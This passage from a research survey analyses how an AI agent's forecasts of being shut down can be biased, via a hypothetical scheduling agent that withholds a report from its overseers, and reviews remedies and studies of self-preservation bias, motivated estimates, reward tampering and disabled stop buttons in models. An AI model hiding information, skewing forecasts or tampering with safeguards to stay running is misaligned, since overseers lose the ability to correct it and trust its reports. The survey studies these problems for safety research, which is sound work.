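Now suppose developers trained the overseer model for accuracy alone, and its errors average zero. The scheduling agent considers 100 ways of keeping the report from its overseers. Each has a task gain of 12 and would actually cut the chance of shutdown from 0.40 to 0.10. The errors in measured interference are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

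A typical plan appears to interfere by about 0.30, but the agent chooses the highest-scoring plan, which is the one with the most favourable error. The most favourable of 100 errors is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.25, from the average. The chosen plan therefore appears to interfere by about 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so it scores 7 and beats plan B.

| Interfering plans compared | Apparent interference of the best-looking plan, on average | Chance that one beats plan B | Chance that one is within tolerance |
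|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1% | under 1% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 66% | 46% |
| 1,000 | close to 0 | over 99% | over 99% |

Qu and colleagues describe a general result called the optimizer's curse, which they credit to Smith and Winkler. Even if a model's score for each plan is unbiased, a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will on average overestimate it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a rule of thumb for the average overestimate when the plans differ little in reality, σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of plans. For 100 plans and σ = 0.1, this gives 0.30, slightly above the exact average of 0.25.

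Nobody has altered anything in this example. The overseer model returns the same figure for a given plan at every penalty weight, so the engineer would find nothing by comparing the agent's forecasts across weights. The engineer would see an anomaly only by looking at which plans the agent chose.

A search can select only for errors that differ between plans. The baseline estimate is the same for all 100, so the favourable error has to be in p(a), the forecast for the plan itself. Similar plans also tend to share errors, so a hundred small variations on one plan are less dangerous than a hundred different ideas. If three-quarters of the variance in the errors were common to all 100 plans, the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-looking plan would then appear to interfere by about 0.175 on average, and would score −5.5.

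### Planners and policies that exploit their models

Jia and colleagues observed this effect in simulated robots. Their planners search for the sequence of actions whose predicted result has the smallest distance from a picture of the goal. On Metaworld, a set of tasks such as opening a door, the sequence that one planner predicted would end closest to the goal failed on 68 of 112 tasks. In all 68, the real result was further from the goal than predicted, typically 2.3 times as far. The distance measure itself was sound. It ranked a successful sequence above a failed one from the same task 98 percent of the time when they applied it to real results, but only 25 percent of the time when they applied it to predicted results.

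Making the search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but full successes fell from 45 to 43. (With a second world model, they rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.) *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports the same pattern in a maze task, where extra optimisation mainly improved the model's score rather than the result.

More search sometimes helps. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and the models predict well, the larger search raised Jia and colleagues' successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. When they reduced only the model's numerical precision, most failures became cases of choosing an overrated plan. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that a wider search raised success on a version of the same task from 12.5 to 67.4 percent, although the top-ranked plan did about as well as a random finalist. A task planner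 can still work with such poor ranking if most of its finalists are good, but an interference penalty can't, because it has to reject bad plans that look good.

Some optimism also comes from training rather than search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* tested several planners and found that the predicted returns for all of them were about 2 higher than the actual returns. The training method fitted the value estimates to the upper end of the data by design. The paper found no evidence that its gradient-based planner exploited the model more than sampling did.

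Policies can also learn to exploit a model. *WoVR* (2026) describes robot policies that practise inside a learned simulator. The simulator's errors build up until it shows successes that would not happen, and training rewards the policy for reaching them. *WoVR* starts some practice runs close to the critical moment, so that errors have less time to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to score how far the simulator is hallucinating, and uses that score to limit the damage. More practice does not replace such measures. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) analyses agents that learn from a world model's grades and derives a performance bound in which the model's bias remains however long training lasts.

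In language-model agents, a forecast may lean towards the outcome the agent is trying to reach. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes an agent in a text-based household game standing beside a CD it needed. The agent forecast that going to the place where it already stood would reveal the CD. This forecast raised the useless move's score from 6.82 to 7.47, above the 7.34 for picking up the CD. However, over 1,590 decisions by three models, the agents' own forecasts changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.1 points, so they did little harm on average. Showing the agents the true outcomes raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

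*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) finds the same kind of overestimation in beam search, where a language model develops several partial answers at once and keeps the ones a scorer rates highest. Widening the search past some point makes the final answers worse.

### Remedies, and which direction is pessimistic

Current-model evaluation does not help with any of this, because the error is already in the model that the agent uses to choose.

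Training the overseer model only for accuracy removes the bias that reward introduces, and stopping the gradient keeps the agent's score from bringing it back. Such training can improve accuracy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a language model to predict how software environments respond raised its forecast accuracy from 69.9 to 78.3 percent. But developers have to keep the agent's score out of the whole development process, including the choice between trained models. If they train ten overseer models for accuracy and keep the one that gives the agent the highest score, they select for a bias in the agent's favour even though no gradient from the score reaches the model.

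Training only for accuracy does not remove the optimizer's curse, which arose in the example with 100 plans even though the model was unbiased. More accurate forecasts reduce it, but only if they are accurate about the plans that the search selects. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added search to an agent called MR.Q and made it perform worse, although its world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, an agent that search improves. They attribute this to estimates of long-run value, which are too high for the unfamiliar actions that search selects. They then trained several value estimators and used the lowest estimate, which improved on earlier methods across more than 50 tasks.

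That remedy is pessimistic about return, but an interference penalty needs pessimism about interference. If shutdown means a low return, the remedy raises every forecast of shutdown. Raising q is cautious, but raising p(a) makes interference look smaller. Since the model will usually be less certain about an unfamiliar plan, p(A) might rise more than q. If q rose from 0.40 to 0.42 and p(A) from 0.10 to 0.36, plan A's apparent interference would fall from 0.30 to 0.06, and plan A would beat plan B.

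For this penalty, the pessimistic direction is a high baseline estimate and a low forecast for the plan, which together make D as large as the evidence allows. (If the designers also penalise raising the chance of shutdown, neither direction is safe, because an inflated q would make it look acceptable to provoke a shutdown.)

A designer with an ensemble of separately trained overseer models should calculate D within each model and take the largest result. Suppose one model gives q = 0.20 and p(A) = 0.05, and another gives 0.60 and 0.15. The differences are 0.15 and 0.45, so plan A counts as interfering by 0.45. Plan B counts as zero because its forecast matches the baseline in each model. If the designer instead combined the highest baseline from any model with the lowest forecast for plan B, plan B would appear to interfere by 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, and the agent would receive a penalty for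 sending its report.

With four models whose errors are independent, taking the largest D for each plan would make the best-looking of the 100 plans appear to interfere by about 0.24 instead of 0.05. The planner must not be free to choose which model to use. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) let an agent use whichever model in an ensemble predicted the best outcome, and the agent favoured the least accurate models. When models whose predictions were far from the average were excluded, the agent used the remaining models about equally often. Excluding them also cut the number of steps that an agent with ten models needed to learn a simple balancing task from 5,850 to 3,300.

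In practice the errors won't be independent, because the models learn from the same records. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied a common type of world model and found that disagreement within an ensemble was a good guide to error over one step but not over a long imagined sequence. The sequences drifted away from what would really happen and towards familiar situations, where the ensemble agreed. If those situations were rewarding, the model overestimated the return. An ensemble of overseer models could likewise agree on a forecast that suits routine nights when the night's report is unusual.

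A designer can also give the planner fewer plans to compare. Jia and colleagues solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks by averaging 30 relevant human-designed or recorded demonstrations. When they let the model choose among the same 30, it solved at most 87. The scheduling agent could pick from ten procedures that its overseers already know, which would reduce the chance that an interfering plan wins from 66 percent to 10 percent, even if all ten interfered. But it would miss any better plan outside the list, including honest ones such as correcting the doubtful entry and reporting the correction.

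## Putting the estimate beyond the agent's reach

A designer can also limit how much the agent can distort the estimate, or what it could gain by distorting it. One published design fixes the agent's score before an action takes effect, another separates the model that learns from the model that plans, and a third assigns the forecasting to a predictor with no stake in the task. All three were designed for other problems, so each needs some adapting before it can protect an interference penalty.

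### Fixing the score before the action takes effect

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, illustrates the problem with an agent that has to reach a target on a small grid. On the way, it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. An agent that cares only about the target goes straight there and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button first, and if they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back to the tile to provoke one. The designers want it to go straight to the target and accept a request if one comes.

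Hudson's transformation replaces the agent's original goal with a new one, as follows:

1. Every action a comes in two versions. In one (a₀) the agent refuses any update to its goal, and in the other (a₁) it accepts. Refusing costs nothing, and a shutdown counts as an update.
2. For each action, a predictor estimates Q(s, a₀). This is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in situation s while refusing updates.
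3. The agent's new reward is Q(s, a₀) whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.
4. The agent gives no weight to rewards from later steps. It still takes the future into account, because Q includes what it expects to follow.
5. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action and before the action takes effect.

An agent that can refuse updates without penalty has no reason to spend effort preventing them. The bonus then makes accepting an update better than refusing it, but gives the agent no reason to provoke a request, because the agent earns it whether or not a request arrives.

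Suppose staying on is worth 30 points to the scheduling agent, the night's work takes 13 points of effort, and withholding the report takes 2 more. Plan B is then worth 0.60 × 30 − 13 = 5 and plan A is worth 0.90 × 30 − 15 = 12, as in the original example. With δ = 1, the transformation changes the scores as follows.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal, refusing | Transformed goal, accepting |
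|---|---|---|---|
| B: send the report | 5 | 17 | 18 |
| A: withhold the report | 12 | 15 | 16 |

The agent sends the report and accepts a shutdown if one comes, and nobody has to estimate q. This depends on the 2 points of effort, because the two plans would tie without them. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that blocking an update always carries some penalty for the agent.

The result also depends on why the agent preferred plan A. If plan A's only advantage is that it saves the hour of computing time needed to write the report, worth 7 points, it still scores 7 points higher after the transformation. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of something else. The transformation does not include an interference penalty, so a designer worried about such side effects would still need to add one.

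### What Hudson proved and tested

The transformation works for any original goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to avoid updates from designated channels, and that until the first request arrives, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. The performance result assumes that an action's effects do not depend on the agent's goal.

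Training may give an agent a goal that matches the intended one only as long as nobody changes the goal. For example, the agent might value the reward figure itself, and so gain by altering its goal or the predictor that evaluates it. Theorem 4.1 shows that the transformed goal gives even this agent no incentive to tamper with either, because the agent has already received its reward by the time an alteration takes effect and gives no weight to the next reward.

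Proposition 4.2 shows that this protection is hard to get in any other way. It assumes that for every action there is another that differs only in making the agent more likely to end up with some particular goal. A goal is then safe from tampering in all its misgeneralised forms only if its reward depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on what actually happens next. Predicted consequences can still count, as they do in Q.

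Hudson trained 64 agents of each of five types on a version of the grid. In the two layouts where a legitimate shutdown request was possible, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of runs. These rates are about the maximum possible, since the tile sent a request only 90 percent of the time. No other type reached 10 percent. Agents that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button to disable the requests in 62.5 percent of runs on one layout and 80 percent on the other.

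In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update on 95 to 98 percent of test grids, compared with about 5 percent for standard agents. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so almost as often when fruit was plentiful, but on 74 percent of grids when it was scarce. Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, and they became much less likely to disable a monitor that could shut them down.

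No agent in these experiments could alter the predictor that evaluated it, so the only evidence for Theorem 4.1 is its proof.

### Charging an interference penalty in advance

Designers could time an interference penalty the same way as the reward, applying w · D(a) after the agent chooses an action and before the action takes effect. If the scheduling agent edits its overseer model tonight, the edit comes too late to reduce tonight's penalty, and the agent gives no weight to tomorrow's. Current-model evaluation also removes the motive to edit the model, but it does so by holding fixed the model that calculates later penalties. Because the agent here disregards later penalties, tonight's penalty has to cover all the interference that tonight's action will lead to.

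The designers would have to keep the penalty out of Q. If they included it in the original goal, Q would include the penalties that later overseer models will produce. Q would then be higher for an edit tonight that lowers tomorrow's penalties, so the agent would again have a motive to make that edit.

The designers would also have to calculate the task gain and the interference on different assumptions. Q assumes that the agent refuses every shutdown, which makes the chance of shutdown zero under any plan, so q, p(A) and D(A) are all zero. The designers therefore need to calculate D for an agent that accepts shutdown.

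Advance charging gives the agent no reason to choose evidence in one step that will lower its penalty in the next. But if the agent can consult sources while it is still choosing a plan, it can lower q before the penalty applies. To prevent this, the designers would have to fix the evidence for tonight's q before the agent starts comparing plans.

Training can still distort the predictions. Hudson's algorithm trains the predictor on actual rewards, which should keep it accurate. But Hudson recommends that the predictor and the part of the agent that chooses actions share most of one neural network, so that people can reasonably read the predictions as the agent's own beliefs. Training the agent to choose better actions therefore changes the predictor too. The timing also doesn't stop a wide search from finding a plan that the predictor misjudges.

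### Planning in a deliberately altered world

Hudson's agent can actually refuse a shutdown. Holtman's designs make an agent plan as if a shutdown would not stop it, which gives it similar motives without the power to refuse.

An earlier design, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), used a balancing reward. In its example, an agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol car production, after which it loses 2 for each one. Electric cars always earn 1. The agent gives up a tenth of its output to lobby for a later press. It would stop lobbying if electric cars earned exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 it would still lobby for a later press, and at 2.5 it would lobby for an earlier one. As in utility indifference, Holtman has the agent calculate the right reward itself when someone presses the button, so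 an error in either direction gives it a motive to interfere.

Counterfactual planning, the later approach, needs no balancing reward. Holtman describes the agent with two diagrams. One shows the learning world, where the agent acts and records what happens. The other shows the planning world, a deliberately unrealistic model built from that record, in which the agent searches for its best action. In the design with an emergency stop button, people in the planning world can press the button, but the agent carries on regardless, so it has no direct reason to prevent a press.

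Another of Holtman's agents takes its reward function from an input terminal. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000. An agent that planned with an accurate model of the world would type in the new function. Holtman's agent plans in a planning world where the terminal's initial function determines the reward for every later step, so it gains nothing by typing in a new one and makes the paperclips.

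An interference penalty could work the same way, with the planning world taking q and p(a) from a fixed copy of the overseer model, which amounts to current-model evaluation. Holtman adds a separate standard for the learning system, which is judged by how closely its predictions match the real world. This standard excludes task reward, so a developer who keeps to it avoids training the forecasts towards convenient answers.

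However, Holtman points out that a model can fit everything in the record while leaving out the effect of the agent's actions. Suppose the scheduling agent has always sent its report on routine nights and withheld it on unusual ones. A model based only on the kind of night would fit the log perfectly. For an unusual night, it would predict a 10 percent chance of shutdown with or without a report, so q would equal p(A) and D(A) would be zero. Holtman's remedies are to prefer simpler models and to have the agent take some actions at random. In this example, a separate program could send the report on randomly chosen nights, whatever the agent had planned.

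### Why the agent might tamper with its own computer

A planning world removes only the motives that its designers anticipated. In Holtman's example, an agent's reward is a paperclip count, which a sensor sends to an input register in the agent's computer. If the learned model is accurate enough to include that computer, the planner can raise the count by making more paperclips, altering the sensor or changing the register directly. The planner is mostly indifferent to the hardware between the computer's inputs and outputs, so it may damage the software that contains its safeguards.

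The scheduling agent would have the same motive if its planning world read D from a file, because overwriting the file would then count as not interfering.

Holtman suggests capping the reward, so that tampering cannot bring a huge gain, and putting alarm sensors around the computer, with a large penalty for setting them off. The scheduling agent can gain at most 7 points by overwriting the file, since plan A scores 12 and plan B scores 5. If it expects a 1 percent chance of setting off the alarm, a penalty above 700 points would deter it. But that estimate also comes from the agent's own model, and if it were 0.1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 7,000. Holtman notes that these measures depend on how accurate the learned model is.

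Another proposal is to add a decoy button that gives the agent more reward than tampering would and is less well protected than the computer. An agent that found an easy way past the alarms would press the decoy first, triggering a shutdown that isn't included in the world the agent uses for planning.

The agent may also have other reasons to control the stop button. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips, and predicts that the threat will work better if the agent first blocks access to the button. The altered planning world does not remove such motives or stop a wide search from exploiting errors in the learned model.

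### A predictor with no stake in the task

The designers could have a separate predictor make the forecast instead of the agent, and reward it only for accuracy. This predictor would gain nothing from a good schedule, but it may still have an incentive to give a false forecast.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains why a predictor that can influence events may gain by distorting its forecasts. Under standard scoring rules, an honest forecast earns the best expected score when it has no effect on events. But these rules also give higher scores, on average, when the outcome is close to certain, so a predictor that can influence events gains by making them more predictable. Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. The predictor scores best if it reports the first figure honestly and says that care would raise the risk above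 90 percent. The hospital then withholds care, so only the accurate forecast is tested.

A predictor for the scheduling agent would be in the same position. Suppose the predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the overseers' actual decision.

| Predictor's report | Plan the agent then chooses | Predictor's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: q = 0.40, p(A) = 0.10 | B | −0.67 |
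| False baseline: q = 0.12, p(A) = 0.10 | A | −0.33 |

The predictor does better by giving a false baseline estimate, although it has no stake in the schedule. Overseers who never see the report are easier to predict, because they will almost certainly leave the agent running. Since the agent doesn't send the report, nobody finds out that q was wrong.

Hudson cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that changing the scoring rule cannot solve this problem for a single predictor. The proof covers rules that treat all outcomes alike and assumes the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

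Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. If the outcome becomes easier to predict, both accuracy scores rise equally and the difference stays at zero. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than the other about the option the decision-maker takes. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the decision-maker will choose the option they would have chosen had they known the truth. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning one where neither predictor could gain by changing its forecasts alone. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee this result.

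Hudson recommends the same arrangement for the predictor that supplies Q in the corrigibility transformation, because that predictor might also steer the agent towards predictable actions.

### Keeping the baseline estimate honest

The baseline estimate is a difficult case for this method. Hudson's main theorem establishes a strict incentive for honesty only about the option taken, but q is a forecast for plan B even when the agent takes plan A. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker judges each option by its own forecast, whereas D judges plan A partly by the forecast for plan B. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover an interference penalty, and much depends on how the designers combine the two predictors' figures.

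Suppose both predictors give q = 0.12. The agent withholds the report, and both score zero. If one switches to the honest figure, 0.40, and the designers use the higher of the two, the agent sends the report. The honest predictor then outscores the other by 0.25 on average, so the shared lie is unstable. But if the designers use the lower figure, the agent still withholds the report, the honest predictor gains nothing, and the lie can continue.

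A more reliable method is to test the baseline occasionally. Hudson shows that predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about every option the decision-maker might take at random, and that the decision-maker can limit the random choice to acceptable options. Sending the report is always acceptable. If the agent sends it on 5 percent of nights regardless of the forecasts, a predictor in the zero-sum pair loses by giving a false q and gains nothing. A lone predictor would still lie, because it would average −0.36 with the false baseline and −0.67 with the honest one.

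Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, with training designed to reward models for influencing the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. Models trained with zero-sum scoring against copies of themselves kept improving on all of these measures. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

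Competition does not correct an error that both predictors share. The theorems assume that all predictors have access to the same information and to the true probabilities. Two predictors trained on the same misleading log could both report 0.12 without distorting their estimates. The agent could also bias them by controlling which records they receive, or search for a plan that both misjudge.

### Does ranking safety first protect the forecasts?

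Nayebi's five ranked objectives differ in how much they depend on the agent's beliefs.

| Objective, in order of rank | What determines its score |
|---|---|
| Deference: wait for approval | The action the agent takes |
| Switch access: keep the off-switch working | The agent's own beliefs |
| Truthfulness | The true state of the world and the agent's observations |
| Caution: preserve other options | The agent's own beliefs |
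| Task | The true state of the world and whether the action goes ahead |

For switch access, Nayebi compares two forecasts of whether the off-switch works, one for the agent doing nothing and one for its chosen action:

U₂ = −| E[switch works | agent does nothing] − E[switch works | action taken] |

The caution objective averages similar differences over a list of things worth preserving. Both expectations come from the agent's beliefs, so the distortions that affect D can also affect both objectives.

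Nayebi's main proof does not rely on the switch-access forecasts. Nayebi first shows that deference outweighs everything else, so the agent always waits for approval. Waiting never disables the switch, so the agent automatically gets a perfect score for switch access. Deference is a good choice for the top rank because an agent cannot improve its deference score by distorting a forecast.

But the scheduling agent could wait for approval without sending its report. Silence would get the full truthfulness score because it contains no lies, and it would have no impact compared with doing nothing. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the caution objective to prevent irreversible actions that people have not approved. The agent could still withhold the report and satisfy all four safety objectives without any distorted belief.

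A designer could close this gap by making D the only measure in the caution objective, with a baseline in which the agent sends its report. The ranking may then strengthen the motive to distort q, depending on whether an honest plan can get a perfect caution score.

If plan B has a D of zero, the agent cannot improve its caution score by distorting q. Its only reason to distort q would be to make plan A acceptable, which gains it 7 points on the task. If the distortion required an unapproved action, such as editing a file, the loss on deference would outweigh that gain. But the deference score covers only actions, so it cannot deter motivated predictions that arise as the agent forms its forecasts. The motive also grows with plan A's task gain, as it does under any lexical constraint.

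If every honest plan appears to interfere a little, the ranking makes the motive much stronger. Nayebi requires the smallest possible improvement in caution to outweigh the whole range of task rewards. Suppose the best honest plan has a D of 0.05 because the report is slightly late. The agent would give up the entire night's schedule to bring its measured interference down to zero, unless doing so lowered its score on a higher-ranked objective.

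The multi-round version gives the agent another motive to distort its predictions, because it scores each round with the beliefs the agent has in that round, a form of future-model evaluation. Nayebi discourages the agent from changing its objectives or their weights by including them among the things that caution protects. That list does not mention the overseer model, and the agent's own beliefs determine whether it counts anything on the list as changed.

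Nayebi's guarantee for imperfect agents does not rule out these distortions either. In the single-round version, the probability of failure is at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where ε_ctrl is the planning error, ε_model is the largest error in the weighted objectives, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. If α is the weight on caution, C is greater than 1/α. An error of 0.28 in D, the difference between 0.40 and 0.12, makes ε_model at least 0.28α. The limit on the probability of failure is then more than

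4 × 0.28α / α = 1.12

A limit above 1 guarantees nothing. The designer cannot fix this by giving caution more weight, because α cancels out.

Nayebi considers an agent that proposes a faulty sensor. Nayebi argues that the baseline depends on how the world behaves when the agent does nothing, which the agent's policy does not control, and that separate monitors could estimate it. This would protect the baseline forecast q but not p(A), so the monitors would have to supply both forecasts.

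## What has been observed in language models

A language model working as an agent repeatedly judges what its principals, the people it acts for, have allowed or would allow, and having permission often helps it complete its task. The same distortions can therefore arise even though language models do not usually compute an interference penalty. Researchers can also use the same test for motive, which is to vary what the model stands to gain while keeping the evidence fixed and check whether its judgement changes.

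Nobody seems to have published the most direct experiment, which would be to ask a model how likely its overseers are to shut it down while varying how much it would lose from a shutdown. In the closest experiments, models either judge their own replacement without forecasting it or make forecasts about something other than overseers.

### Judging its own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 invented scenarios in which a new system could replace a deployed one. The new system's average score across several standard tests was up to 5 percentage points higher. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as its possible replacement, and the test scores were the same both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old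 system when it was the old system and installing the new one when it was the new one.

A consistent judge would never make this reversal. Thirteen of the 23 models made it in more than 40 percent of scenarios, and the rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering. A model that answered at random would make it a quarter of the time, but it would make the opposite reversal just as often, and the opposite reversal was extremely rare among the models tested. In the deployed role, models cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario never mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they were candidates. The reversals were most common when the scores differed by less than 2 points, which left the most room for judgement.

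This pattern is consistent with motivated prediction, because the models assessed the risks differently depending on their role, even though the evidence stayed the same. But a prompt assigned the role, so a model may have argued for the side it was given without expecting the harms it described. The models were also recommending a decision, not predicting what someone else would decide.

A model with a low reversal rate may still have poor judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test results and told each model its true name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Longer reasoning reduced reversals, from 69.8 to 37.9 percent for the open model gpt-oss-20b, but perhaps partly by helping models recognise the test.

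A related bias appears even when nobody threatens to replace the model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action as safer when they believe they took it themselves, especially when they have just generated it. The scheduling agent always writes its own schedule. If it thinks the doubtful entry is harmless for that reason, it will underestimate the chance that overseers who read the report would stop the agent. The underestimate could be plain error, because the bias does not depend on any reward for leniency.

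### Estimates that follow the stakes

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts and estimates directly. Models are asked for quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on the world's giraffes. The prompt asks for the most accurate estimate, but it also mentions a bet under which the user will give money to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Half the trials swap the two causes.

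Betley and colleagues set each threshold at the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an answer on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on the good side about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58 percent of the time.

The written reasoning suggests how this happens. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an answer below 40 million to trigger the good donation. Its estimate started at 54 million and fell to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, mostly because it lowered its guess of how many spots each giraffe has. Throughout, it repeated that it was giving its honest estimate. Models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate would not have triggered the good donation. The scheduling agent could distort its predictions in the same way.

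Betley and colleagues say that a model that manipulates its estimate while denying it is either unaware of what it is doing or dishonest. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good donation, but models' answers to the user mostly left this out, which is closer to misreporting than to a lack of awareness. For the Claude models, the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

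In a more realistic version, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Some models may have taken the question to be about the particular investment. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models, a question that can't sensibly be read that way.

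These biases were often small, and none of the questions were about overseers. A model that showed no bias might have had no preference between the outcomes. Whether a model would distort a forecast of its own shutdown therefore depends partly on whether it prefers to stay on.

Models can also be biased in one direction without any such stake. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on mirrored pairs of scenarios and found that 14 gave good outcomes too much probability relative to bad ones. Only Anthropic's frontier models had the opposite bias. An optimistic model that considered shutdown a bad outcome would underestimate both q and p(A) by mistake, and much of the error would cancel out.

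*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) varied the model's objective in a business setting. Under a mandate to protect profits, models identified the same risks in the same evidence but rated them as less severe, even when the mandate said that missing a real risk would be costly. The ratings shifted only when the mandate favoured a conclusion, and they shifted more when its wording was more forceful. If the mandate had only made models more willing to accept risk, their severity ratings would have stayed the same. Similarly, the scheduling agent would change q itself, as well as its choice of plan. The ratings do not show whether they matched the models' own estimates of severity or were only what the mandate seemed to call for.

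### Reasoning trained towards a conclusion

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, by using reinforcement learning to give it a preference. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded it for recommending risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs, respectively. Over ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and learned from the best and the worst. The researchers then tested it with a "constitution", a set of written principles requiring the opposite of what they had rewarded.

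As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly twisted its principles in their written reasoning to justify this. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and raising awareness, which would lead to change.

To measure this, Howe and Carroll gave a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the constitution, the question, the reasoning and a description of signs of motivated reasoning, such as logical jumps and vague statements. It scored each case from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One author also scored 50 cases from one setting on this scale. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. When the scores were divided into low and high, agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Motivated reasoning increased in all five settings.

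The strongest evidence comes from two models that Howe and Carroll trained with opposite rewards, one to prefer safe options and the other to prefer risky ones. Each explained away principles that favoured the opposite choice. Both started from the same model and were given the same kinds of question, so the difference must come from the rewards. This is close to motivated prediction, though the models were interpreting written rules, not forecasting anyone's decision.

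The models received no reward during the test, so their motive also came from training. Setting the penalty weight to zero during the test would not remove the bias. Hudson found that describing a goal in a prompt could make models less likely to disable a monitor, but Howe and Carroll's results suggest that earlier training can override such a description.

Their main prompt made rationalisation easier in the four settings about options and payoffs, because the model had to say what it thought was correct before going through the principles. When they only told models to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. The scores also measure the quality of an argument, which can be poor because a small model is confused. A high score does not show that the model set aside a more accurate reading of the principles.

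Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of rationalization inside three small models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours option B. They called an answer motivated if the hint changed it to B, aligned if the model would have chosen B anyway, and resistant if the model kept a different answer. The comparison works like the test with a zero penalty weight, with the hint in place of the penalty.

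They then trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict motivated answers about as well as GPT-5 nano could after reading all of it. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than GPT-5 nano. For two of the three models, a probe could also identify the hinted option from the model's final state more than 86 percent of the time.

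The outcome can therefore be predictable before the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. But unlike a stake in the outcome, an expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that follows such a hint may be updating its beliefs sensibly and only failing to mention why. The probes detect that the hint will influence the answer, but they do not show that the model preferred B.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models and found that no model's responses closely followed the human pattern. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. The models received the same information and questions as the people had. The highest correlation with the human results in any single study was 0.53, and each model's average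 was between −0.08 and 0.42, where 1 would mean the same ordering of conditions. Several comparisons were impossible because models declined to answer too often.

This is consistent with the other experiments, because the prompts appealed to party loyalties, which a model with no assigned persona may not have, and a model could be biased in ways that people are not. But it is a reason not to assume that what leads people to deceive themselves will affect a model in the same way. A test of shutdown forecasts needs a stake that has been shown to affect the model being tested.

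### What agents believe their users have allowed

Deployed agents more often have to judge what they are permitted to do than predict a shutdown. Even people can find the limits of permission unclear. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of such judgements, notes that an automated judge may treat something in the context as permission where a human would interpret it more narrowly.

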